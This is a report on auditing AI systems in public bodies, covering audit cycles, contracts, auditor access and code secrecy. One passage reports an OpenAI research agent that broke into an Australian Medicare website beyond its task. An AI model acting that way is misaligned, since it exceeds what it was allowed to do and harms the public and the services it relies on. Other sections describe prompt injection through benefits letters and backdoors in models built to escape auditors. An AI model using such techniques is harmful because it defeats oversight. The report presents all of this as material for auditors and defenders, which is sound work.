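Spain's National Security Framework (ENS), a royal decree, sets security rules for public bodies. Article 31 requires an audit at least every two years for systems above the lowest security category, and an extra one after substantial changes that could affect the required security measures. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding a given vulnerability (*p* = 0.5), two-yearly audits alone would leave it in place for an average of three years, plus repair time. The decree doesn't rely on audits alone. Article 10 of the official text, BOE's *Real Decreto 311/2022* (2022), is titled "Continuous surveillance and periodic re-evaluation".

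The framework covers AI systems like any other information system, but the table of measures in its English version, *RD 311/2022 of 3 May* (2022), has none specifically for AI. An auditor can still raise prompt injection under the general measure on risk analysis, which requires a body to identify the most likely threats. Two other measures that matter for AI depend on the system's category. Change management is not compulsory in the lowest category, and supply-chain protection is compulsory only in the highest, so a body that rents its model could meet the rules for a medium-category system without the supply-chain measure. The instruction on how to conduct the audits, BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2018* (2018), predates today's AI assistants, and its consolidated text records no amendments.

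OCEX (2026), a guide for Spain's regional audit offices, proposes a lighter review of basic cybersecurity controls because full audits take so much specialist time. It warns that this review doesn't count as the ENS audit required by Article 31, so a public auditor's report doesn't necessarily meet that requirement.

The United States has a shorter cycle. OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) explains that the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires each federal agency's inspector general or an independent external auditor to evaluate the effectiveness of the agency's whole security programme every year. An AI assistant falls under that programme, but FISMA doesn't single out AI, and an agency could get a good rating without anyone having tested its assistant for prompt injection.

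Yearly evaluations can also use old criteria and reach the public late. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the small council's security as effective for the year to 31 March 2026, using metrics dated 3 April 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general published the fiscal year 2025 *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) on 14 July 2026, more than nine months after that fiscal year ended.

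Federal agencies' AI-specific duties come from the White House budget office's AI rules. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* describes a watchdog report that found the Department of Agriculture had missed several of these duties, including minimum risk standards for high-impact systems due by April 2026. The department listed about 84 uses of AI but relied on staff to report them once a year. A system launched just after the yearly count could run for months before auditors learned of it.

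### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an ordinary Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare site and found a way to make its server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

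| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in, at around 4–5am | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
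| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The prime minister said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the agent had reached credentials, but according to a later headline on the site that carried iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*, the agent had accessed "credentials".

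A good audit before June might have found the vulnerability. But the agent needed about an hour to break in, and even monthly checks would have left the vulnerability open for weeks on average. An audit in July might have found and closed it without revealing the June break-in, unless the auditors had also searched the logs for signs of past attacks. A list of changes to the website would not have warned anyone that an agent on a research task was about to attack it.

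The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and not suited to identifying a novel incident of this kind. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

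The breach triggered an extra review. The government gave every department six months to take stock of its ageing systems, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). That may remove similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, but the next break-in could still happen between reviews. To learn of one quickly, the benefits office would need alerts for unusual commands on its servers and an email address for outside warnings that staff monitor at all hours. Services Australia had an address for such warnings, but its staff checked the inbox once a day, and OpenAI's email sat there for almost 36 hours.

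## The staff, tools and contract rights an in-house team needs

Monitoring an inbox at all hours takes several people, and a regional benefits office may not employ that many who understand AI security. The same few staff would also have to do audits, maintain the automated checks and press the contractor to make repairs. Even a good team can examine only what the office's contracts allow it to see.

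### The skills, and who can share them

The audit of the benefits assistant drew on five kinds of knowledge, which one person rarely has.

| Skill | What it contributed | Where a small office might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | Found the password in the code's history and the search that covered every district | A security engineer or a hired tester |
| Machine learning | Designed the letter tests and worked out what 300 clean attempts prove | A specialist hired for a few weeks |
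| Data protection | Checked how long the supplier keeps its logs | The office's existing data protection staff |
| Audit method | Set the scope, kept the evidence file and wrote the report | The internal audit unit |
| Knowledge of the service | Recognised a draft that left out a relevant fact | A caseworker on loan |

One person can reasonably cover both audit method and data protection, since much of the work in each is comparing records with rules. Application security and machine learning are harder to combine. A tester skilled at breaking into websites may not realise that 30 letters containing the same instruction can amount to a single attempt. The team can easily borrow a caseworker who knows the service, but a caseworker who helps write the manipulated letters shouldn't also take part in the exercise that measures how many of those letters caseworkers catch.

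An office that rents its model needs less machine-learning expertise than it might expect. Gomez and colleagues separate audits of a model's behaviour, which require scarce AI specialists, from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and logging. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do most of the second kind. A conventional security tester could have made three of the four main findings in the benefits office: those about the search, the email tool and the password. Only the finding about letters that changed a draft required someone who understands how language models fail.

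### In-house, mixed and central teams

Gomez and colleagues compare in-house, outsourced and mixed audit teams for AI companies. They find that a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists, offers the best balance. An in-house team is the safest with sensitive material, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Outsourcing exposes the most material, and the hired firm may also be selling consultancy to the company it audits.

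The case for a mixed team is stronger in a public office than in an AI company. Gomez and colleagues assume that AI developers already have deep technical expertise and can attract top talent, but a benefits office cannot attract such talent. Letting outside specialists in is also less risky for the office, because it has no model weights, so it avoids the risk at an AI developer that an outsider might gain access to those of a dangerous model. If the office uses invented claimants, the specialists can run most of their tests without opening a real case file.

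A mixed team can protect secrets by restricting what its specialists see, but their conclusions then depend on the quality of the answers they are given. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence.

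Gomez and colleagues don't consider a central team that serves many bodies, although governments already use such teams.

| | Fully in-house | Mixed | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the service | Strong | Strong if the office's staff lead | Weak without a local guide |
| Specialist skills | Hard to hire and keep | Available by the day | Enough work to employ specialists full-time |
| Independence | The auditors work for the office | The office pays the specialists | The auditors don't answer to the office's managers |
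| Likely problem | One resignation removes a skill | Knowledge leaves with the specialists | The office has to wait its turn |

This report counts a central team as an external auditor, even if it belongs to the same government, because the office does not employ the team's staff. An office that lets such a team read its code is already granting controlled access.

A small office can sensibly employ two or three auditors who know the service and follow up on repairs, and get attack testing from a central team or a hired firm. The office can change this arrangement later. Gomez and colleagues describe how the British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixed team, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

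### A staffing estimate for ten systems

Suppose an institution runs ten AI systems, three of them as risky as the benefits assistant. All the figures in this estimate are assumptions, and an institution should replace them with figures from its own records as soon as it has some.

| Work | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits of three high-risk systems | 60 days each, every year | 180 |
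| Full audits of seven other systems | 20 days each, every two years | 70 |
| Tests after changes | Two changes per system, 5 days each | 100 |
| Maintaining automated checks | 4 days per system | 40 |
| Following up repairs | 3 days per system | 30 |
| **Total** | | **420** |

If each auditor has 160 days a year for this work after leave, training and administration (also an assumption), the institution needs 420/160, or about 2.6 people. Three people would have to cover five skills. Hiring a specialist for 15 days on each high-risk audit would save only 45 days and reduce the need to about 2.3 people. The institution would therefore hire specialists for their expertise, since they hardly reduce the number of permanent staff.

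The estimate depends most on how often the systems change. If every system changed every month, testing after changes would take 600 days and the team would need almost six people. If automation cut each of those tests from five days to one, the team's total workload would fall to 440 days, or 2.75 people. An institution whose suppliers update their models often should automate these tests before it hires a fourth auditor.

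These figures leave out the contractor's repair time. They also leave out the time auditors would spend sorting through the output of AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, which can be considerable.

### What AI tools can do for defenders and attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking skills on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a small, weakly defended one. By December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

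Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real office with alert staff would be harder to break into, especially with the public version of the model. Still, $50 is far less than a day's pay for a skilled tester. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

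Defenders can buy the same help. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes another exercise, in which the institute's staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a test copy of their own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data by combining five steps. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding that route cost less than £150 in model use, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

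The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger pilot across nine UK government organisations. Participants met every week for a month and used AI models to scan the government's public code. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each before staff time. Some were critical, including a flaw that let any outsider run code on a machine behind a key digital service by posting a specially written comment. Others were vulnerabilities that staff already knew about and had guarded against.

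The pilot's teams could send the code to AI companies with little further review because staff had checked it before publishing it. The next phase will include closed code. The benefits office would first have to find out whether the contract allows the auditors to upload the contractor's program to another company's model.

The two UK exercises suggest that an office doesn't need the newest model to scan its code. The Coordination Centre found that many models performed about equally well on narrow, well-defined tasks, and every model in the institute's exercise found something worth fixing. The choice of model matters more for breaking into a defended network, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show. If an older model fails to break into the benefits office, a newer one might still succeed.

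Attackers get these abilities soon afterwards. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the supplier's safeguards, four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the latest jumps. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so an office gains a great deal from fixing the ones it already knows about.

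### CISA gets the tool after losing the staff

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assesses security across the federal government, much as a central team would. In April 2026 it was short of staff and tools. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce and that President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like". CISA also had no access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to more than 40 companies and organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The National Security Agency was already using it.

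By early July CISA had Mythos, and three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agency was using it to scan government code (Satter, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). One said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the scanning, and two said the work had already uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the vulnerabilities were, and the sources gave no figure for repairs.

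CISA therefore went from having no access to government code to scanning it in under three months, much less time than it would take to replace a third of a workforce. A few people can run a scan, but each agency whose code has a vulnerability needs someone who understands that code well enough to fix it.

A team can also lose a tool through no fault of its own. When Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, called Fable, the White House demanded that the company ban foreigners from running it. This led to a worldwide shutdown that lasted until around the start of July. A benefits office in Europe that had built its nightly checks on Fable would have had to stop them. Checks that work with models from at least two suppliers would be safer.

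### When finding outpaces fixing

Suppose the institution with ten systems runs an AI scan that reports 200 possible vulnerabilities. If the auditors need half a day to check each one, the list will take them 100 days, nearly a quarter of the 420 days in the estimate. At the AI Security Institute, asking a model to review source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could tell which "critical" findings were real. Some findings described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that the code already handled elsewhere.

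Suppose 60 of the 200 are real and the contractor can repair ten a month, so the last repair comes after six months. If the auditors meanwhile find 15 new vulnerabilities a month, the list grows by five a month. A better scanner would only make it grow faster. The earlier formula for how long a vulnerability lasts treated the repair time *R* as fixed, but *R* increases as the queue grows.

Finding vulnerabilities early can help even a team that is slow to fix them, if it helps the team decide what to deal with first. The benefits office can have the contractor repair the search across districts before an outdated library that nobody can reach. It can also turn off the email tool the same afternoon and wait for a proper repair. The Coordination Centre's participants concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", even though they fixed every critical weakness they found.

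The office also has to install updates from outside suppliers and check that the assistant still works, whether or not its own auditors have found anything. The head of the NCSC warned in November that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

AI can also write repairs, but an office has to use them carefully. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports another NCSC official's warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One reason is that an attacker whose program fails can try again, whereas a faulty automatic repair at the benefits office could stop payments to thousands of claimants. The office needs someone to test each repair before it goes live, and that person's time may limit the pace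 of repairs more than the search for vulnerabilities does. The office should therefore measure how many repairs it and the contractor complete each month before paying for more scanning.

### When a supplier holds the code

Internal auditors can inspect anything kept in the benefits office, but the contractor may keep the AI assistant's source code on its own machines. Whatever powers the law gives official auditors, the office's own team mostly has to rely on what the contracts allow.

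The auditors need permission to attack their test copy of the assistant. The model's supplier has to agree too, because the attack letters will pass through its servers. Otherwise, the supplier might mistake the auditors for criminals and block the office's account, which would also stop the real assistant.

**The right to inspect** should cover the source code and its history, the prompts, the list of outside libraries, and the supplier's own test results. An office that plans a mixed team also needs the right to show this material to hired specialists and to run AI tools on it. If the contract lets only the office's employees read the code, the specialists may have no more access to it than the claimants' association.

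**The right to be notified** should cover new model versions, changes to prompts, newly discovered vulnerabilities and break-ins. The office also needs repair deadlines, or the contractor alone will decide how long a vulnerability goes unfixed.

These rights cost least before the office signs the contract, because afterwards the contractor knows that replacing it would be expensive. Competition is another reason to secure the code early, according to the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Public procurement and [AI] source code transparency, a (downstream) competition issue*. In a 2020 case where one public body had passed software to another, the EU's Court of Justice required such bodies to have the source code and to give it to firms bidding to maintain or develop the software, so that the original developer had no unfair advantage.

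Sanchez-Graells argues that the same test should apply to software contracts in general, including those for AI, but draft contract clauses developed under the European Commission treated access to source code as optional. The ruling concerned cooperation between public bodies, so it may not cover an ordinary purchase. But an office that does have to show the code to the contractor's competitors will find it harder to argue that an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement must not see it.

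### The US government's AI clause

In the autumn of 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, issued a standard clause for buying AI systems built on large language models. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause took effect on 19 October as agency policy, and formal rulemaking will follow. The technology blogger Law Zava gives the most detailed account of the testing and notice terms in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

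| What the clause provides | Limit |
|---|---|
| The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its users have it | The contractor only has to make best efforts to provide the tools |
| The government can try a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | The contractor only has to make reasonable efforts |
| The contractor gives notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards or makes the system perform worse | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
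| The contractor gives notice within five business days of learning that another company will withdraw the model | The contractor cannot postpone the withdrawal |
| The government gets a summary of an AI agent's recorded actions and the sources it looked up | It covers only what the system records |
| The government can stop using the model at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |

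The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a supplier could not use its standard terms to remove these testing rights. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and pass its main duties down to subcontractors whose models process government data. In the benefits office, those subcontractors would include the technology company that runs the model.

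Under such a clause, the benefits office could automate its 300 letters and run them on the real system. The listed purposes of the government's assessments include safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so the assessments could cover prompt injection. The right to automated tests may not let two skilled people spend five days adapting their attacks, so an office that wants this should write it into the contract.

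The notice periods are short for an audit. Gomez and colleagues expect a review triggered by a change to take six to eight weeks, longer than the 30 days' notice for a major version. In an example from Law Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would withdraw a model on 30 November, 61 days later. If a contractor took the full five business days to pass on the news, the office would have 54 days to test a replacement. An office with its letters, expected answers and pass marks ready could do that comfortably, but one that first had to write the tests might run out of time.

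The contractor also can't give notice of a harmful change it hasn't noticed. If a new version follows hidden instructions more readily and nobody at the contractor has tested for this, the seven-day period never starts. The office would still need its own nightly check with 50 invented letters.

Reactions to the clause were mostly favourable but cautious. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it a significant improvement on earlier drafts, while a technology industry group still sees obstacles for companies that want to sell to the government. The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may test for, could mean different things to different people. Vague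 terms are also a problem for auditors, who cannot judge a system fairly against an undefined criterion.

A regional benefits office lacks the GSA's bargaining power. It could copy the clause into its next contract, as Law Zava recommends for private buyers, or buy jointly with other offices. None of the provisions in the table lets auditors read the contractor's source code, so the office would need a separate term for that.

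## What an auditor can find with and without the source code

The value of a contractual right to read the source code depends on what an auditor would miss without it. The benefits office's own auditors had the code, and the table shows which of their findings an auditor with less access could have made.

| Flaw | Queries only | Queries and model weights | Code and its history, settings and logs |
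|---|---|---|---|
| A password in the code's history | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| An outdated library for reading PDF files | Sometimes visible, if a file causes a crash | The same | Visible |
| A search that covers every district's files | Visible only if an answer repeats something from the wrong file | The same | Visible |
| A leftover tool for sending emails | Visible if the auditor gets the assistant to use it | The same | Visible |
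| Letters that manipulate the draft | Visible | Visible, with less searching | The route is visible, but not whether the model obeys |

### The benefits assistant at each level of access

With black-box access, an auditor can log in to a test copy as a caseworker, upload letters and read the drafts. This is enough to find prompt injection, but it may not reveal the missing permission check. If the model receives a file from the wrong district and the draft shows no sign of it, the auditor will wrongly record a pass. Malformed PDF files might crash the outdated library, but the crash alone wouldn't identify the library. The auditor can't find the password this way, because the assistant gives the same answers whether or not an old version of its code contains one.

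Many outsiders have less access than this. Members of the claimants' association cannot log in as caseworkers. They send letters and receive decisions that a caseworker has edited and signed, so they can't tell whether an odd decision came from the model, the code or the caseworker. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers and civic groups depend on organisations to grant access voluntarily, and sometimes get only documents.

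Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a hidden instruction raises the probability of "approve" from 2% to 30%. The draft still recommends refusal, but the auditor knows the instruction's wording is worth refining.

White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can calculate which changes to a letter push the model most strongly towards approval, instead of guessing. But the password, the library and the permission check are not in the weights, so an auditor with a complete copy of the model could still miss all three.

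Outside-the-box access makes these three flaws easy to find. The auditor can repeat the office's own checks for passwords and outdated libraries, and read the lines that run the search. But an auditor who gets only the current version of the code would still miss the deleted password, and one who can read everything but cannot query the assistant can't test whether a letter manipulates it.

### Is black-box access enough?

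Casper and colleagues argue that querying an AI system without access to its internals is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot study the components separately. If 300 letters containing invisible text fail to manipulate a benefits assistant, the model may have resisted them, or a filter may have removed the invisible text. In the second case, an attacker could succeed with visible text. When a query does reveal a failure, auditors learn little about the cause.

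A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of manipulated tests. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A contractor could similarly adjust its system to the office's 300 letters if it saw them in advance.

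*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for auditing systems by querying them. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum that auditors need, and access to the whole process of building a model often unnecessary. If a letter changes a draft, the test shows what the system did, whereas a suspicious line of code might never run. Auditors can repeat the same tests after the supplier replaces the model, and the tests cost less than an inspection and reveal no trade secrets. Cen and Alur concede that querying cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

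They suggest deciding how much further access to give by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a claim and the acceptable error rates, then works out what evidence could refute the claim. This works well for the benefits office. Queries can test the claim that fewer than 1% of letters from this pool change the draft. To test the claim that the model never receives a file from another district, the auditor needs the search records or the code, because the drafts don't reveal everything the model received.

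The two papers disagree less about source code than their conclusions suggest, because both are mainly about models. Casper and colleagues value code chiefly because it saves auditors time in setting up tests. It matters more in a security audit, because many of the flaws are in the code itself. The weights matter less to an office that rents its model. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, were first developed on an open model whose weights were available. This office's auditors could prepare their letters in the same way, so the contractor's code is more useful to them than the supplier's weights.

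### When the institution shares only some of its data

An institution may offer outsiders a sample of records or a set of statistics instead of full access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how much this limited access misleads auditors. They simulated audits for racial bias with two public US datasets, one covering 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and the other containing 221,702 records of New York residents. They trained one model to predict whether a parolee would reoffend and another to predict whether a New York resident had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of the data for the audit, repeated this with 100 random splits, and compared the results from the full audit data with those from degraded versions.

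| What the auditor received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added to protect privacy | Mostly reliable, unless the sample was small or the noise very strong |
| Individual records with the model's predictions | Reliable if the sample was large and complete |
| Individual records without predictions, so that the auditor had to rebuild the model | Reliable under good conditions, but the auditor needed more data |
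| Synthetic records, which imitate the real ones statistically | Misleading, because they hid or understated the bias |

Small samples could even reverse the result. In one case, the share of Black parolees whom the model labelled likely to reoffend was seven percentage points higher than the share of white parolees. Yet 25% of samples of 500 people, and more than 10% of samples of 1,000, showed bias in the opposite direction. Leaving out an important predictor made a strongly biased model look fairer than it was.

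These experiments measured fairness. Security is probably harder to audit from partial data, because bias is a pattern across many people that good totals can reveal, while a break-in may leave only a few traces. Suppose 40 of the benefits office's 100,000 search records show a file from the wrong district. A random sample of 1,000 records would miss all 40 about 67% of the time. Monthly totals would hide them unless someone was already counting searches across districts. If the office removed the caseworkers' districts to protect privacy, even the full records would not reveal them. A program that generates synthetic logs might never reproduce such rare events.

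Outsiders who lack access to a system can sometimes audit a replica instead. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the French group La Quadrature du Net audited the family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm in 2023. The group could not query the model, so it built a replica from what it knew of the design and tested it on invented profiles of typical claimants. This is feasible for a risk-scoring model, but a claimants' association could not rebuild a large language model. A replica would also not contain the contractor's password.

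### Flaws between the parts

The missing permission check is a flaw in how the search, the access rights and the model work together, and each part could pass its own test. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on audits that look for such flaws, which they call system integration audits. They screened 4,259 documents, most of them from searches of six databases in November 2024, and kept 58.

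Nearly 75% of the audits in those documents were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors directly. Davis and colleagues suggest that limited access may explain why insiders are so involved, since the evidence for an integration audit is often spread across several organisations. They describe an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which dependence on vendors for data and models limited what the auditors could examine. In another case, auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to the rest.

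The review supports the idea that access shapes audits, but it can't show how many flaws auditors missed because their access was limited. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and only 5.2% concerned public services. The searches also predate the past two years of work on AI agents. An audit confined to the model would miss the benefits office's permission flaw, and such audits seem to be common. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and 3% to the full system.

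### A trigger that random queries will miss

Suppose a programmer preparing a demonstration of the benefits assistant adds a line that skips the income check if a claim's nine-digit reference number is 731604258. There are a billion possible numbers. If an auditor submits a million claims with random reference numbers, the chance of hitting the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

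or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about three billion claims. At ten a second, that would take more than nine years. A former employee of the contractor who remembers the number needs one claim.

An auditor with the code could find the line by searching for fixed numbers. The code also reduces the number of tests needed. If the program uses the reference number for nothing else, the auditor can test that part of it with only two claims, one with the special number and one without. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe the general method in *Accountable Algorithms*: if analysts can establish from the code that a program treats a class of inputs identically, one test covers the class. The method doesn't work for the language model, which may respond differently to two letters that differ only by a comma.

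An auditor who reads the source code can still miss a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent to other programmers. They also cite a backdoor (a hidden way to make a program misbehave) that went unnoticed for years in Juniper's network security products despite expert review.

### Backdoors planted in a model

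A dishonest supplier could hide a trigger in the model instead of the program. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some such backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on the bank's tests, but the company can get any applicant approved by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the loan amount.

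The first method works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. An auditor limited to queries would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. More queries don't help in practice, so this backdoor is much harder to find by querying than the one-in-a-billion trigger.

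The guarantee covers only auditors who send queries. Someone who inspected the model might notice the part that checks signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks (2025)* built this type of backdoor for image classification and found that it needed a lot of extra computation.

The second method also works against white-box auditors. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training program, and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. An auditor who read the training program's source code would find nothing wrong with it, because the trainer did not change it.

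Both proofs assume that the trainer is malicious and that no practical computer program can solve certain mathematical problems. The second proof applies only to simple models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters (2026)* notes that these have a single layer, with weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a modern language model has many layers.

Later researchers have tried to remove that restriction. One approach covers language models by disguising the whole model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* describes it as far from practical. That paper studies deep networks whose weights the auditor can see. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space (2026)* extends provable undetectability to image classifiers that someone else has already trained. It also describes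 earlier work on language models with backdoors that no efficient auditor can trigger, even with the weights, although an auditor might still detect their presence.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker can install a backdoor only if the model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

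Kaneko's defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor usually gets only after an attack or through successful red teaming. The result also doesn't cover a supplier that alters the weights or the random numbers. The benefits office has neither the weights nor such examples, so it cannot rule out a backdoor in its rented model. The contractor's source code wouldn't help with that, but the office can use it to check what a backdoored model could do, for example whether it could send an email or open another district's files.

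### What the source code leaves out

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair, and an institution could cite them to justify withholding its code from outsiders. They were writing mainly about accountability to the public, but much of their argument also applies to security.

The source code alone is not enough for an audit. Even experts miss flaws in it. Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in widely used encryption software, resulted from a common programming error and remained in public code for two years. The best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it because its structure was slightly unfamiliar. The code's behavior also depends on the software around it, since the same line can behave very differently with another version of a library.

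An auditor who reads the program used to train a machine learning model learns which method the developers used, but not the rule that the model learned from the data. The benefits office's program contains even less information about the model, because it only sends the letter to the supplier and saves the reply. To find out whether the model will obey a sentence hidden on page three, the auditor has to send the letter.

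Some causes of harm lie outside the software. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than code, so technical tools cannot guarantee its absence. Reviewing code for security has a similar limit. If caseworkers sign drafts without reading them, a manipulated draft becomes a decision, and no review of the program would reveal their habit.

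Whether an auditor needs the source code depends on the flaw. An auditor can find prompt injection without it, and could also find the missing permission check in complete search records, provided they are genuine. Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which an intruder can rewrite. They propose that developers build systems so that certain facts about them can be proved while the code stays secret. This could work for a rule that the designers specified in advance, but the benefits office's contractor did not build such a system. Testing the running assistant could not replace searching the code's history for passwords.

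Kroll and colleagues call black-box evaluation, which relies on queries alone, the least powerful of the available methods, and they consider testers who can see the code better at finding bugs. Their objection is to treating disclosure as a complete solution, which gives the office little reason to refuse an auditor who wants to both read the code and test the system.

Even that auditor needs separate proof that the code under review is the code in use. Kroll and colleagues note that people can doubt whether a disclosed rule was the one applied to them. That doubt would have been justified in the benefits office, where the contractor could have shown an auditor the current program in good faith while the forgotten pilot copy was still running an older one.

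## Whether keeping source code secret makes a public system safer

An auditor who reads the benefits office's code can quickly find an old password or a line that skips the income check for one reference number, and so can an attacker. The security case for secrecy starts from this fact. People disagree about how much the code helps an attacker and whether hiding it delays repairs.

### What secrecy does for a defender

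Source code reduces how much an attacker has to guess. A fraud ring that had the contractor's program could see how the assistant removes invisible text from letters and look for a kind of text that it misses. If the ring already practises on a rented copy of the model, it could also rebuild the rest of the assistant around that copy, and would have less need to risk sending test letters to the real system.

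Reading code used to take experts a lot of time, which gave dull government programs some protection. AI has made it much faster, as the UK government's pilot scan of its own public code showed, and attackers could have run the same scan. Spain's national cryptology centre has also cited security in opposing the release of a public program's code.

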